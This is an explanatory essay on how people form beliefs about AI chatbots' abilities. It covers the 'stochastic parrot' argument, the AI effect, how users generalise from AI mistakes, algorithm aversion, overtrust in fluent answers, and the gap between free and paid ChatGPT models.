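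Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database will probably consider it unintelligent but accurate. A library catalogue isn't intelligent, but people don't expect it to invent books. Mishra worries that people with this belief will trust chatbots too much. But most Americans doubt the information AI gives them, so many people with this belief may think the database is full of errors. They may also have thought little about the question before a pollster asked it.

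The database answer is also less wrong than it once was, because many chatbots can now search the web before responding. They still write the response themselves, though, and can misreport the pages they find.

Only 51% of the Searchlight sample knew that an AI "hallucinates" when it makes things up. Another 21% thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. But some people evidently know about the problem without knowing the word, since most people in the survey by Eom and colleagues accepted that AI's answers might be wrong.

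*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) reports that 90% of users rated the chatbot they had just talked to as at least somewhat intelligent, while 78% called it empathetic and 75% conscious. People who had used AI a lot before gave similar answers to those who hadn't. "Somewhat intelligent" is a low standard, but the result suggests that most people don't find chatbots stupid when they talk to them.

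Those ratings cover different qualities. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes between believing that a model has experiences, such as emotions, and believing that it has intelligence, such as the ability to reason and plan. Someone who calls a chatbot "just autocomplete" may mean that it has no experiences or that it can't work anything out. A chatbot could lack experiences and still be able to work things out.

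### Whether a text predictor can reason

The correct answer in the Searchlight survey is also the starting point for a newer version of Lovelace's argument, that a language model only predicts text and therefore cannot reason. Its most famous slogan is "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means random. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), where they described a language model as a system that strings words together according to how words combined in its training text, without reference to their meaning.

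People now use the phrase "stochastic parrot" to dismiss AI, but Bender and colleagues used it to warn that language models could do harm if people mistook them for experts. They worried that readers would see meaning and intention in fluent text that had neither, and that the models would repeat the prejudices in their training data.

The argument's premise is mostly true, but it leaves out the later stage of training, in which engineers reward a model for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. After that stage, the model's output is no longer simply a prediction of what someone on the internet would have written.

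The conclusion doesn't follow even for a model trained only on prediction, because "predicting text" describes the model's task, not how the model does it. Suppose a model has to predict what comes after the equals sign when a text multiplies two eight-digit numbers. There are about eight quadrillion such pairs, far more than any collection of text could include, so a model that was consistently right could not have memorised the answers and would need some method of multiplying. Training a model to predict text can therefore lead it to develop ways of working things out, though it may also leave the model with crude rules of thumb if those predict the text well enough.

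In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. When they changed this activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position. It had apparently developed something like an internal board because this helped it predict moves.

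Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a model on taxi routes in New York. The model nearly always gave valid directions, but the map implied by those directions contained streets that don't exist, and the model did much worse when the researchers added detours. Tests on ordinary journeys alone would have suggested that it had learned an accurate map of the city.

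The model that Jo tested on the car wash question always failed when given only the question, and always succeeded when given fuller instructions and some added facts. No one could have worked out which result to expect just from knowing that the system predicts text.

The argument is stronger as a reason to doubt a model's accuracy. A model trained to predict text learns to produce common false statements as well as true ones, and it can produce a plausible sentence when it has no information, so fluent writing is poor evidence of accuracy. The argument also gives some reason to doubt that a model understands the word "car" as a driver does, since it has learned about cars from descriptions. Philosophers disagree about how much understanding can come from text alone.

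A common reply is that people match patterns too. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) cites Benoît Monin, a Stanford psychologist, who says that each advance in AI brought the complaint that it was only mimicry and pattern matching. He objects that humans also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts. This is a good answer to the claim that pattern matching rules out intelligence, but it doesn't show that any particular program is intelligent.

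### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. If this tendency were strong enough, no amount of progress would make machines seem intelligent.

The usual example is chess, which people had long considered a test of intellect. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, many decided that the machine had won by mere calculation. They had a good case, because Deep Blue examined enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing except play chess. Its victory showed that a machine can play chess extremely well without general intelligence, so it was reasonable to stop using chess as a test. Dropping every test as soon as a machine passes it would be unreasonable, though, and the best way to avoid this is to say in advance which achievements would change one's mind.

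Language is a more awkward case for people who doubt that machines can be intelligent. In *Computers and the Nature of Man*, Grabiner (1986) writes that the question of whether machines can think goes back to Descartes in the seventeenth century. Descartes believed that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, and Turing included "use words properly" in his list of things machines supposedly could not do. Chatbots now give sensible answers to a very wide range of questions, though not to all of them.

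In 2023, the psychologists Santoro and Monin published experiments on whether news of AI's progress changes what people consider essentially human. They began with ten human attributes they considered shared with AI, such as logic, memory and language, and ten they considered distinctively human, such as humour, morality and relationships. According to Simmons, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each, and gave humans higher ratings on all 20. The gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

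The researchers then divided about 800 other people into two groups. One group read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

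The project consisted of five studies with 5,111 participants. In the later studies, the researchers tested whether the result came from thinking about any humanlike thing, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. They also found that briefly mentioning AI's advances was enough to produce the effect. Santoro and Monin's summary gives the direction of the change but not its size, so it may have been small.

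Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that AI shares with humans, but this didn't happen. People who read about AI considered logic no less essential to being human. Santoro and Monin called their result "the AI effect", but it is milder than what that name usually means, because their participants only gave more importance to what machines lack. Someone who decides that love is the essence of being human can still think that AI is extremely intelligent.

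Studies of art come closer to showing that people change their standards. The preprint *Moving the Goal Posts* examined discussions in Reddit's art forums and reviews on the art website Artnet. After ChatGPT's release, the people writing there gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI. Other events around that time could have caused the change, so the researchers also ran an experiment. When judging a human-made sculpture, participants who had first judged an AI-made one gave more weight to such criteria than those who had seen only human-made sculptures.

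*Defending humankind* (2023) found that people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as made by AI, because they considered it less creative and felt less awe. The difference was greater among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Since the artwork was the same, its quality can't explain the difference. But some people value art partly because a person made it, so the label gives them relevant information and doesn't just trigger prejudice.

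Contact with AI can also make people seem less special. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) reports that people who had encountered language models saw attributes of mind as less uniquely human. Kim and McGill found in *AI-induced dehumanization* that machines with social and emotional skills led people to credit them with humanlike minds and then to see other people, particularly employees, as less human. This did not happen when the machines' abilities were clearly unlike humans'.

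## How people judge an AI's ability from its mistakes

People also judge a chatbot by its answers, whatever they believe about how it works. A woman might see a chatbot advise someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. She knows that nearly any adult would have answered correctly, so she concludes that the chatbot is less capable than nearly any adult. She therefore doesn't expect it to be good at tax law, which most adults find much harder.

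Judging ability from mistakes is sensible with people. Their abilities tend to go together, and they usually learn easy things before hard ones, so someone who can't add fractions almost certainly can't do calculus. The inference is much less safe for a system with an uneven ability profile, meaning strengths and weaknesses that don't follow the human order from easy to hard tasks. If such a system fails the car wash question, that may reveal very little about how well it handles tax law.

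The same inference can go wrong with people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, give the example of someone whose basic grammar mistakes in a second language make them seem poorly educated to native speakers. The mistakes are basic only for people who grew up with the language.

### A worked example

Some made-up figures show how much depends on the ability profile. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is expert-level, meaning it can do difficult professional work as well as a human expert. The system then fails an easy question.

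Someone who sees an AI get a question wrong might judge it as they would a person. Suppose human experts fail the question 1% of the time and non-experts fail it 20% of the time. Out of 100 experts and 100 non-experts, 1 expert and 20 non-experts would fail, so the chance that someone who failed is an expert is 1 in 21, or about 5%.

But suppose expert-level AIs fail the question 10% of the time, and weak AIs fail it 20% of the time. Out of 100 of each, 10 expert-level systems and 20 weak ones would fail. A system that failed would then have a 10 in 30 chance, or about 33%, of being expert-level. The man should think less of the system, but he shouldn't dismiss it.

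He can make the opposite mistake when the system solves a hard problem. In the last two rows of the table, which are also made up, weak AIs solve such problems much more often than non-expert humans do.

| What happened | How often for experts | How often for non-experts | Chance of expert level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy question, human figures | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Fails an easy question, AI figures | 10% | 20% | 33% |
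| Solves a hard problem, human figures | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| Solves a hard problem, AI figures | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The result depends on how much more often one group fails or succeeds than the other. People have a rough idea of this for other people because they have spent their lives around them. Hardly anyone knows it for AI systems, and it can change whenever a company releases a new model.

More failures would lower the probability further, but only if they are separate pieces of evidence. With the AI figures, failing a second, unrelated easy question would reduce the chance of expert level from 33% to 20%. Failing the same question again might barely lower it. The twenty wrong answers Jo received to the bare car wash question therefore count as evidence closer to one failure than to twenty.

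The example is about capability, but someone who needs a reliable system has good reason to care about a 10% failure rate on easy questions, even if the system is expert-level.

### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux call the habit of judging AI by the human scale "human projection". In their model, a person assumes that an AI has a single level of ability, and that it finds tasks difficult to the extent given by

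perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a λ of 1 assumes that AI finds hard exactly what people find hard. Someone with a λ of 0 knows what AI really finds hard.

To test the model, the researchers needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not match their difficulty for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how hard each was for people by the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the adults. Its failure rate was about a fifth whether people found the problems easy or hard.

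In the first experiment, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. Everyone tried each problem themselves first and earned a little money for accurate estimates. On average, the first group gave ChatGPT an 80% chance, which was close to its real score. But they overestimated it on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones, giving it about 90% on the easiest and 65% on the hardest.

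Difficulty affected the estimates for ChatGPT about half as much as those for people. Participants may have partly understood that ChatGPT is different, or they may have expected it to be better at mathematics than most people. Among the tenth of participants with the highest opinion of human test-takers, estimates for people fell with difficulty at almost the same rate as the estimates for ChatGPT.

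Calling this a bias would be harsh, because nobody had told the participants which problems ChatGPT tended to get wrong. Without that information, it was reasonable to guess from how hard the problems are for people. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people may project human difficulty onto AI because they have limited information. They don't claim that newer models have the same flat pattern of results as ChatGPT 3.5.

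The researchers then showed participants ChatGPT's answer to one problem, told them whether it was right, and asked them to revise their estimate for another, hard problem. Going by the study's regression results, estimates fell about 5 percentage points more after a failure on an easy problem than after a failure on a hard one, and rose about 13 points more after a success on a hard problem than after a success on an easy one. Both differences are in the direction the model predicts. In this experiment, a problem's difficulty for humans affected estimates more when ChatGPT succeeded than when it failed.

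In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the same kind of inference across a much wider range of subjects. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 sets of tasks, including law, literature and logic puzzles.

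For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom probably wouldn't change anyone's opinion of the model's arithmetic. People evidently don't treat every answer as a sign of general intelligence, which counts against the simplest version of the ability model.

To find out when people generalise, the researchers trained a small language model on the judgements to predict when someone would change their estimate. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a correct one. The human judgements had a similar pattern. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would probably not change anyone's expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer might well. People assume a competent system will get easy questions right,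 so they learn more when it gets one wrong.

### What projection does to people's choices

Misjudging an AI matters most when people decide whether to use it. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people who assume an AI has a single level of ability will tend to use it for everything or for nothing. Someone who finds that it beats humans at one task will infer that it beats them at the others too.

In one experiment, 117 people each made 60 choices between a human and an AI to solve maths problems, which were either blue or green. Humans solved 78% of the blue problems and only 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants learned after each choice whether the problem had been solved, and at the end they chose who would do a final batch of each colour. The best strategy was to give the blue problems to humans and the green ones to the AI.

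Half of the participants used an AI that had a name and seemed to type out its answers. The others used the same AI presented as a "black box", with no human touches. In the first group, 55% chose the best plan and 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 73% and 15% in the second. The groups were small, and the difference in how many chose the best plan was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). But the results suggest that making an AI seem human encourages people to judge it as they would a human, which here led them to use it too much.

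The researchers found the opposite effect in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. To see how the type of misunderstanding affects people, the researchers collected pairs of real conversations in which Dewey's answers were equally useless, but one misunderstanding was much more reasonable than the other. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install a car seat is as useless to the parent as advice on the best brand of baby food, but it is a much less strange mistake because a human might have misheard the question that way.

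The participants were parents or people expecting a child. Of these, 451 saw the more reasonable mistakes and 454 saw the stranger ones. The stranger mistakes lowered participants' expectations of Dewey's performance 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and lowered their trust 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some parenting articles, 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the reasonable ones. Few people went on to use Dewey (about 6, or 1.3%, of those who saw the stranger mistakes and 15, or 3.3%, of the others), so the result for actual use is much less certain.

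Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction a mistake, because parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful. But the participants saw only failures, so they didn't know this. In some systems, a strange misunderstanding might also be a real warning sign, for instance that the software has retrieved a page at random. The experiment clearly shows that people respond to how human a mistake looks, but it is weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so.

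### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Well before ChatGPT existed, psychologists had found that people judge machines harshly for making mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to predict how well business students had done, using information from the students' applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the main task, some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and saw how accurate they were. Others made 15 predictions of their own, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus.

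The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, which had 2,367 participants in total. In the studies about business students, people's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. In the other two, which involved ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

In all four studies that made this comparison, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of people who had also seen the human predictions, although 83% of them had seen the model do better. Among only the people who had seen the model do better, the drop was still statistically significant in three of the four studies. This is algorithm aversion, a preference for a human judge over an algorithm after seeing the algorithm err, even when the algorithm errs less.

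Participants were more forgiving of their own mistakes than of the model's. In the first study, people with no experience of either method rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had only watched the model rated it 2.49. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among people with no experience and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

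Anyone who had expected the model to be precise had good reason to lose some confidence in it. Its predictions of a student's percentile, or rank out of 100, were wrong by 23 places on average. But participants who made predictions alongside it were wrong by about 27 places. They had seen both sets of results, so they had little reason to bet on their own predictions over the model's.

In a fourth version of the experiment, participants chose between the model's predictions and another person's, and those who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose it. Pride in their own judgement therefore can't fully explain the effect. It may contribute, since people were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was another person's predictions rather than their own, although this comparison is between separate studies.

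Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) concluded in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement, which seems to contradict all this. The earlier studies they reviewed had mixed results. People relied on their friends more than on recommendation software when choosing books, films and jokes, and people imagining themselves as patients were more likely to follow a doctor's recommendation for an operation than a computer's. In experiments with logic problems, however, people favoured the computer.

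Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are easier to reconcile than their names suggest. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in human predictions, but seeing its mistakes reduced that confidence. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could also explain some of the conflict, because it makes people expect too much of a machine on some tasks and too little on others.

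*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly. Chatbot users can edit an answer or ask again, which may be one reason so many people use tools they say they don't trust.

These results may not fully apply to chatbots. The statistical model's errors varied in size, but nobody would have called them absurd. A chatbot can answer one question very well and give a ridiculous answer to the next, so how much a mistake lowers people's opinion of its ability probably depends more on the kind of mistake.

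### Blaming all AI for one system's failure

People also generalise from one AI system's mistakes to other AI systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, that compared reactions to failures by AI and by humans in government work such as allocating benefits and law enforcement. Participants generalised more broadly from the AI failures. For example, hearing that a program has miscalculated a disability payment tends to make people expect mistakes from other programs, while a clerk's error has less effect on what they expect from other clerks.

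The researchers think this happens because people see AI systems as an outgroup, a group they don't belong to. People generally think the members of an outgroup are more alike than the members of their own group. On this account, participants thought algorithms were much like one another, rather than simply disliking them.

Longoni and colleagues call it overgeneralising when people count one AI system's failure against others, but how far it should count depends on what the systems have in common. If two government offices use the same program, a fault in one office's system is almost certainly in the other's too, whereas two clerks have different minds and training. A formula for calculating benefits has so little in common with a chatbot that the formula's failure is almost no evidence about the chatbot.

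A mistake by one company's chatbot only sometimes predicts how other companies' chatbots will answer. Nearly all the models in *The Model Says Walk* favoured walking to the car wash, so anyone who saw one of them fail could fairly have expected most of the others to fail too. But ChatGPT's first answer to Margolis about blades of grass was a poor guide to what the other chatbots would tell him.

### Believing fluent answers

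Most of the evidence so far is about people who know that an AI has made a mistake. In ordinary use, nobody tells people whether an answer is correct, and they tend instead to overestimate the AI's accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), used three models. Two answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and the third answered trivia questions.

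People overestimated the accuracy of all three models and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer chosen at random, participants had rated the correct one higher about 59% or 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers, which can be used to estimate its confidence. By the same measure, the models' probabilities were more informative, separating correct from incorrect answers about 75% to 78% of the time. Very little of this information reached the participants, because the explanations sounded convincing whether the answers were right or wrong.

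Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at spotting errors. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People who said they knew more about the subject were not clearly better at spotting errors either. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people who rated their expertise in a subject above 50% scored 60% on telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 58% for those who rated it lower.

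The choice of questions probably exaggerated the overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have rated the answers too highly for that reason alone. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants had so much trouble telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

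People trusted an answer much less when its explanation began with words such as "I am not sure". The researchers calculated that people's ratings would match a model's real accuracy more closely if the model used such phrases only when its internal confidence was low.

Asking a chatbot how confident it is may not have the same benefit. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which people and four language models estimated how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting the results of American football games. Both groups tended to be overconfident. A model's internal probabilities can therefore be informative even when its statements about its own ability are not.

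### When people expect too little and when they expect too much

Whether people underestimate or overestimate an AI depends largely on whether they can recognise its mistakes. Everyone can see what is wrong with advice to walk to a car wash, but very few can spot the mistake in a plausible paragraph about inheritance tax, so most people are likely to count it as a success. Because people find inheritance tax difficult, this apparent success makes the system seem even more impressive.

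The same way of reasoning can therefore lead to contempt or to excessive trust. Someone may laugh at a chatbot's answer about the car wash and later accept its wrong answer about a will. If people notice mistakes mainly on easy questions, the chatbot will seem to fail at trivial things and do well at serious ones, whatever its actual error rates.

Which error people make also depends on what they expected beforehand and which task they are predicting. People who think of computers as precise, like the participants who had not yet seen the statistical model perform, start with high confidence, so their confidence can drop further. In the mathematics experiment, the same participants who underestimated ChatGPT on hard problems overestimated it on easy ones.

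More capable models don't necessarily solve the problem. Vafa and colleagues describe a model that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. It can do more than a model limited to arithmetic, but someone who sees its advanced work may give it basic calculus problems that it will get wrong. When the researchers compared eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if mistakes mattered little, but worst if they mattered so much that a user would want to be 99% sure of a correct answer. The second result is uncertain, because the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from simulated human judgements.

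Overestimating and underestimating AI are both harmful. According to In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, people who overestimate a chatbot may rely on it too much for legal advice or mental health support, while sceptics may ignore useful feedback from a language-learning app or refuse help from AI in medical triage. These errors don't cancel out when different people make them.

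Dreyfuss and Raux also modelled how projection affects people's use of an AI as it improves. In their model, users who project human difficulty onto the AI start using it later than they should, then use it too widely, including for tasks that humans still do better. If this is right, someone who dismisses AI because of its silly mistakes may not come to trust it gradually, and could instead switch suddenly to trusting it too much.

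## How the systems people use and read about shape their judgement

People judge what AI can do in general partly from a sample of its answers, including some they have seen from one or two chatbots and others they have heard about from friends or the news. An unrepresentative sample will make their estimate wrong even if they judge every answer in it correctly. A larger sample of the same kind won't help much, because a thousand answers from an old free chatbot are poor evidence of what the best current agents can do.

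### Karpathy's argument

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who has also led AI work at Tesla, argued on X that people disagree about AI partly because they have used different systems. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes the two groups he had in mind. One group tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed an opinion of AI from its silly mistakes. The other uses the newest models professionally for programming, mathematics and research, through agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

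Karpathy argues that many people judge AI by free or outdated models. He also argues that recent progress has been greatest in technical work, so even someone who pays for the best model may notice little change if they mostly ask it for advice or help with emails.

Karpathy explains the difference between tasks by how engineers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts and the training process rewards the good ones. This works best when a computer can check the result, for example by running a program's tests. No such check exists for whether an essay is moving or advice is wise. He also thinks AI companies concentrate on technical work because businesses pay more for it.

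ChatGPT's voice mode is Karpathy's best example of people judging AI by an older version. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), writing about Karpathy's post, observed that people naturally expect the AI they can talk to to be the smartest one. At the time, however, the voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which meant its model was about two years old. Videos of it failing simple questions were therefore fair evidence about the voice mode but misleading about OpenAI's best models. Those videos are now out of date even for the voice mode, which since September has been able to pass harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on the user's plan, according to *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések*, the Hungarian page of OpenAI's release notes.

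Karpathy's experience of AI is also unusual. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reports that he told a podcast he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to AI agents. Someone who watches agents rebuild software all day has excellent evidence of how well they program, but may expect too much of the same systems in work where nobody can check the results automatically.

Axios divides people into three groups: power users, who run agents around the clock; doubters, who still associate AI with glitchy chatbots and viral failures; and resisters, who understand AI and want no part of it. Resisters may reject AI because they think it works. These are a journalist's categories, and Axios doesn't estimate how many people belong to each. Some people fit none of them, such as the Epoch AI researcher who tried the best systems on real work and still had doubts.

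### Free and paid access

Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users at the start of December, about 8% of the more than 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week. In February, Search Engine Land reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers, more than 9 million paying business users and more than 900 million weekly users, which puts the share who paid between 6% and 7%. That share has since risen, but the number who don't pay has grown by about a quarter of a billion.

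These figures are rounded, come from OpenAI, and cover only its products. They also don't count the non-paying users who have a better system at work or use a competitor's. But they make it very likely that a typical user's impression comes mainly from whatever OpenAI offers for free.

For a long time, people made little use of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning without the user choosing it from a menu. Willison (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as saying that the share of free users who used reasoning models each day had risen from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, from 7% to 24%.

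Before the change, over 90% of Plus subscribers did not use the reasoning models on a typical day, although they were paying for them. Some had no need to, since a better model helps little with simple tasks such as converting ounces to grams. The daily figures also leave out people who used reasoning occasionally. Still, the sevenfold increase in use soon after the switch became automatic suggests that many people had been judging ChatGPT by a weaker model because it was the default.

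Free access has improved greatly since then, but not steadily. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped switching free users to reasoning automatically. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) notes that they could still select it from a menu each time. Most people had ignored that option when they had it before.

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model for everyone. NDTV's *OpenAI Gives ChatGPT A Smarter, Sharper Default Model, Free for Everyone* reports OpenAI's statement that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on subjects such as law and medicine. Three months later, free users received GPT-5.6 Luna, unlimited text chats and a "Think" button for harder questions. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5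 Instant in a test on financial, medical and legal questions.

Both reductions come from OpenAI's internal tests, and neither shows how common mistakes still are. A fall from 50% to 19% and a fall from 5% to 1.9% are both reductions of 62%, but only the second would satisfy someone who wants to rely on the answers.

Luna is still not the model that subscribers use. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* points out that the Think button makes Luna reason for longer but doesn't switch to a stronger model. OpenAI objected to the article's suggestion that free users were getting a worse experience, saying that Luna was better than what they had before. The Decoder accepted this but maintained that the quality gap between the free and paid versions was hard to miss, but that many people were unaware of it because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT".

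Newer models and paid models both scored higher in an OpenAI test of web research. Clubic's *GPT‑6 pour tous* reports that scores rose by 1.5 to 2.4 points from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6, which free users received in October in its Luna version. In both generations, the paid model scored about a dozen points higher than the free one. On this test, then, paying made at least five times as much difference as waiting for the next generation. Other tests might give a different ratio.

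The difference has since grown again. On 23 November, OpenAI began to give subscribers GPT-6.2 in ordinary chats, while free users stayed on GPT-6 Luna. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2*, on the Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна, the score for understanding images rose from 47.4% to 71.7% between versions. Free users also have no access to "dots", the agents OpenAI introduced in September. According to Mediasat, a dot works without waiting for a prompt and has its own computer to browse websites. Someone who has only used a free chatbot may never have seen an AI system carry out a task.

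### Access without use

People with access to better systems don't always use them for difficult work. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that the Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median subscriber, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces). Among active users of the Enterprise plan, which employers buy, 14% had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis.

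OpenAI calls the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it a "capability overhang". The company benefits from this description, because it implies that the product is fine and customers should use it more. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* treats the idea that users are the bottleneck as a story that suits the industry. The amount of reasoning a model does is also an imperfect measure of the gap, since a model can reason at length about a trivial question.

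The technology analyst Benedict Evans sees similar figures as a problem with the product. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he notes that 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day. He suspects that people who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week would struggle with a better model too, either because an empty text box gives them no ideas or because a chatbot is the wrong tool for what they need.

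If Evans is right, Karpathy's explanation needs a small correction. Some people think poorly of AI because they haven't seen the best systems, but others haven't looked for better systems because AI has never been much use to them. Their experience shows accurately how useful current products are to them, but it is weaker evidence of what the systems can do, and weaker still of what AI systems will do in five years.

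### How quickly an impression goes out of date

METR's time horizon provides a rough way to estimate how quickly an impression of the best systems becomes outdated. If the horizon doubles every d months, after t months it is 2^(t/d) times as long. OpenAI's report on the capability overhang uses METR's estimate of about seven months for d. The table compares this with a doubling time of four months.

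| Age of the impression | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times |

The doubling time therefore matters more the older the impression is. Someone who last tried a leading model three months ago has a fairly current picture at either rate, but after two years they would be wrong by a factor of 11 or 64, depending on the rate.

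But a horizon that is eight times as long doesn't make a system eight times as useful. Under the simplified formula for success rates, with b, the steepness of the curve, set to 1, a model whose 50% horizon grows from one hour to eight improves from 86% to 98% on ten-minute tasks and from 20% to 67% on four-hour tasks. A person who only asks for small jobs might not notice the improvement, while a person who hands over half a day's work would see a system that usually failed become one that usually succeeds.

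This gives Karpathy's two groups another reason to disagree, even if they use the same model. Chatbots could already do the longest tasks that most people give them, such as drafting a letter, so the ability to do longer ones makes little difference to those people.

METR's tasks are mostly in software, so a longer time horizon on them doesn't show that a model has improved as much at judging a poem or noticing that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Usefulness also depends on things the time horizon doesn't measure, such as whether the system can open the right files.

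### The mistakes that become famous

People also form opinions from mistakes they read about. In May 2024, soon after Google began putting AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its US search results, people widely shared screenshots of summaries that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce and eating rocks. The system had drawn on a joke in an online forum and a satirical article. In 2026, the popular examples were simple riddles such as the car wash question.

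Famous mistakes are poor evidence of how often AI makes mistakes, because people share the most ridiculous ones. Suppose each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asks ten questions a week, and only one answer in a million is absurd. There would still be 12,000 absurd answers every week, more than enough for people to keep posting new ones on social media. If the rate fell to one in ten million, there would be 1,200, and someone who sees two or three a week would notice no improvement.

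Some famous mistakes are common, though. The car wash question became popular because anyone could repeat it, and most of the models researchers tested favoured walking. An example that thousands of people have reproduced is evidence of a weakness, whereas a single screenshot may be forged or show a rare error.

Audits avoid this problem by choosing the questions first and counting the mistakes afterward. The best-known audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from public broadcasters in many countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and judged the answers. Nearly half of the answers had at least one significant problem, most often with sources, such as a claim that the cited article didn't support.

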